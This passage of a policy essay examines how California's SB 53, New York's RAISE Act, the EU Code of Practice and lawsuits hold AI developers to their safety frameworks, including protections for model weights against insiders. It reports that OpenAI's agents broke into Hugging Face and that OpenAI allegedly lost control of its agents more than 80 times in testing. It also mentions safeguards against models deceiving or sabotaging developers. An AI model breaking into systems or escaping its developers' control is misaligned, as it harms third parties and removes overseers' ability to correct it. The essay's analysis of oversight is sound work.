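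The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The description must therefore cover insiders. But California sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by describing weak controls and following them.

The law doesn't define "unreleased" either. It most naturally describes weights that the developer hasn't published, which would include the weights of most commercial models. But a company could argue that a model is released once customers can use it.

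If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that term. The company can also release a model under the revised framework before it publishes the justification.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 at $16 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of sales. The law doesn't specify whether a security standard that a company ignores for a year counts as one violation or many.

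SB 53 also has a gap on theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group copied a model, SB 53 would not normally require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured or killed. It would be better for the state to learn of the theft early, while the police might still find the copy.

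The law helps employees more. Staff who manage the risk of critical incidents can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Under the second ground, an engineer who finds a weakness that makes model weights easy to steal may have a protected complaint even if the company's policy permits the weakness and no promise has been broken. If risk management isn't part of her job, though, she has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

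It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's policy the law covers. In a footnote, Anthropic writes that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. A company could break a promise in its better-known policy and argue that the promise was never part of its compliance framework. The law would still prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

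A 2025 draft of the California law included yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two more bills intended to strengthen safeguards for AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

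The federal government could weaken enforcement of these promises. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Other laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, which could fill the gap California left when it dropped its audit requirement.

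The European Union requires more under its AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include outside non-state attackers and insiders. The Code also lists measures, such as background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

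This is the closest any of these rules comes to a minimum standard for insiders. It also covers contractors, which matters when a developer's weights sit in other companies' data centres. But the Code doesn't set a RAND level, so each company still decides how strong an attacker to plan for, and the European Commission has to judge whether the result is adequate. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

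The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains nothing comparable. CBS News describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". Those controls might well cover access to model weights, but a company that let them lapse would not be breaking the law.

### Would any of this have stopped the May 2025 amendment?

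None of these laws applied on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders. But the amendment is a useful test of them, because it weakened a security promise shortly before a release.

| Rules | Forbidden? | Delayed? | What Anthropic would have had to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Only if the board refused | No | The new text, before it took effect |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | If the change was "material", the new text and a justification by 13 June |
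| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, since the security goal must cover insiders | No | The new text, to the Commission's AI Office by 21 May |
| White House accord | No | No | Nothing |

Anthropic published the change and its reasons in time to satisfy California's rule. It had called the change minor, so it might have argued that the rule didn't apply.

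Under the European Code, signatories have five working days to give the AI Office an updated framework, so the deadline here would have been the day before the release. Officials could have done little in one day, but they could have asked afterwards why Anthropic's security goal did not cover theft by the people best placed to steal the weights. It might have been enough for Anthropic to reply that it still had two-person approval and other controls on these people, and that the Code covers what a company does as well as what its policy promises.

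California's SB 53 would have mattered more in determining whether Anthropic was violating its old wording just before it adopted the new one, as Ryan Greenblatt suspected. Those few days could be a violation under the law even though the company later changed the rule, and the Attorney General could investigate instead of taking the company's word for it. An auditor like those Illinois will require could also investigate, though probably months later.

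The laws mostly let a company lower its security standard, but they make it riskier to fall below that standard without lowering it first. A company that expects to fall short therefore has a reason to amend its framework early.

### The first complaints

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The complaint concerned protections against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, not against theft. The group said OpenAI had to have these in place for any model with High cyber capability.

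Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it released with the model.

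OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous.

OpenAI also wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. This counts somewhat in its favour, because a company that takes a precaution shouldn't be worse off than one that waits for proof. But if the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project argued.

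The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed, so nobody outside the company has settled what the sentence meant.

California did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws. The state sued on 16 November.

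On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can, however, rest on a breach of another law. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but responded to his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

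If California struggled to get details of an attack that OpenAI had publicly admitted, even with subpoena powers, that is discouraging for anyone hoping a regulator could check how well a company protects its weights. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which would be far more serious for a large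 developer than a $1 million fine.

California Attorney General Bonta may have a second source of leverage. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, he announced that he had negotiated concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A company can't rewrite a concession to a state official as easily as its own policy, though a phrase this general would be hard to apply to the security of model weights.

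In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits also filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups argue that these companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that the developers "must be stopped". Private groups can't seek penalties under SB 53, but unfair competition law lets them ask for a court order if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging. Nonprofits may find such a loss hard to prove.

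Both lawsuits are new, and no court seems to have ruled on the main claims in either. They would also be easier to win than a case about weights, because the agents' victims can describe what happened to them, while a company's weak security has no victims until someone exploits it.

### Do legal duties make promises vaguer?

When a company has to obey whatever it publishes, it has a reason to publish less. Suppose it promises that a second person will approve every request for access to model weights. Fifty engineers each making two requests a week would make 5,000 requests in 50 weeks. If a software fault lets one in 500 through without approval, the company has broken its framework ten times and risks up to $10 million in Californian penalties. A company that promised only "appropriate access controls" would probably face no penalty for the same fault.

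OpenAI's reply to the Midas Project supports this worry, since a company can defend itself by calling its own wording ambiguous, which it couldn't do if the wording were clear. OpenAI has also published its more concrete rules on containing models in blog posts rather than in the framework.

But the frameworks were getting vaguer before SB 53 could have been the reason. Anthropic replaced its list of security controls with a general outcome in October 2024, and xAI and Google loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025. In 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its framework and called specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", but Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year. SB 53 may have given developers another reason to want flexibility, but there is no good evidence yet of how much it matters.

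Vague wording also protects a company less than its lawyers might hope. When Anthropic and Oliver Habryka disagreed about whether a cloud provider's executives were "insiders", Anthropic's own officers made the final decision. If the same dispute arose over a legally binding framework, a judge would decide, and might prefer the meaning most readers would take from the text. Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on the wording of OpenAI's framework, and his claim that the company misled the public also covers assurances it gave elsewhere. Moving a promise from the framework to a blog post therefore doesn't remove the legal risk, though saying nothing might.

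Lawmakers can also limit vagueness by specifying what a framework has to contain. California requires a description of security practices, which can still be vague. The EU Code goes further by requiring companies to name the attackers they plan to stop. Lawmakers could also ask for numbers, such as how many people can copy the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones.

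Regulators would then have to respond proportionately to small breaches. California already ties the size of a fine to severity, so ten brief lapses that a company finds, fixes and reports need not lead to large fines. Heavy penalties for such lapses would give companies good reason to go back to vague promises.

Publishing precise security promises could help a thief, but companies don't have to make all of them in public. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. A company could commit in that copy to a specific limit on outgoing data, and the AI Office could check it without publishing the figure.
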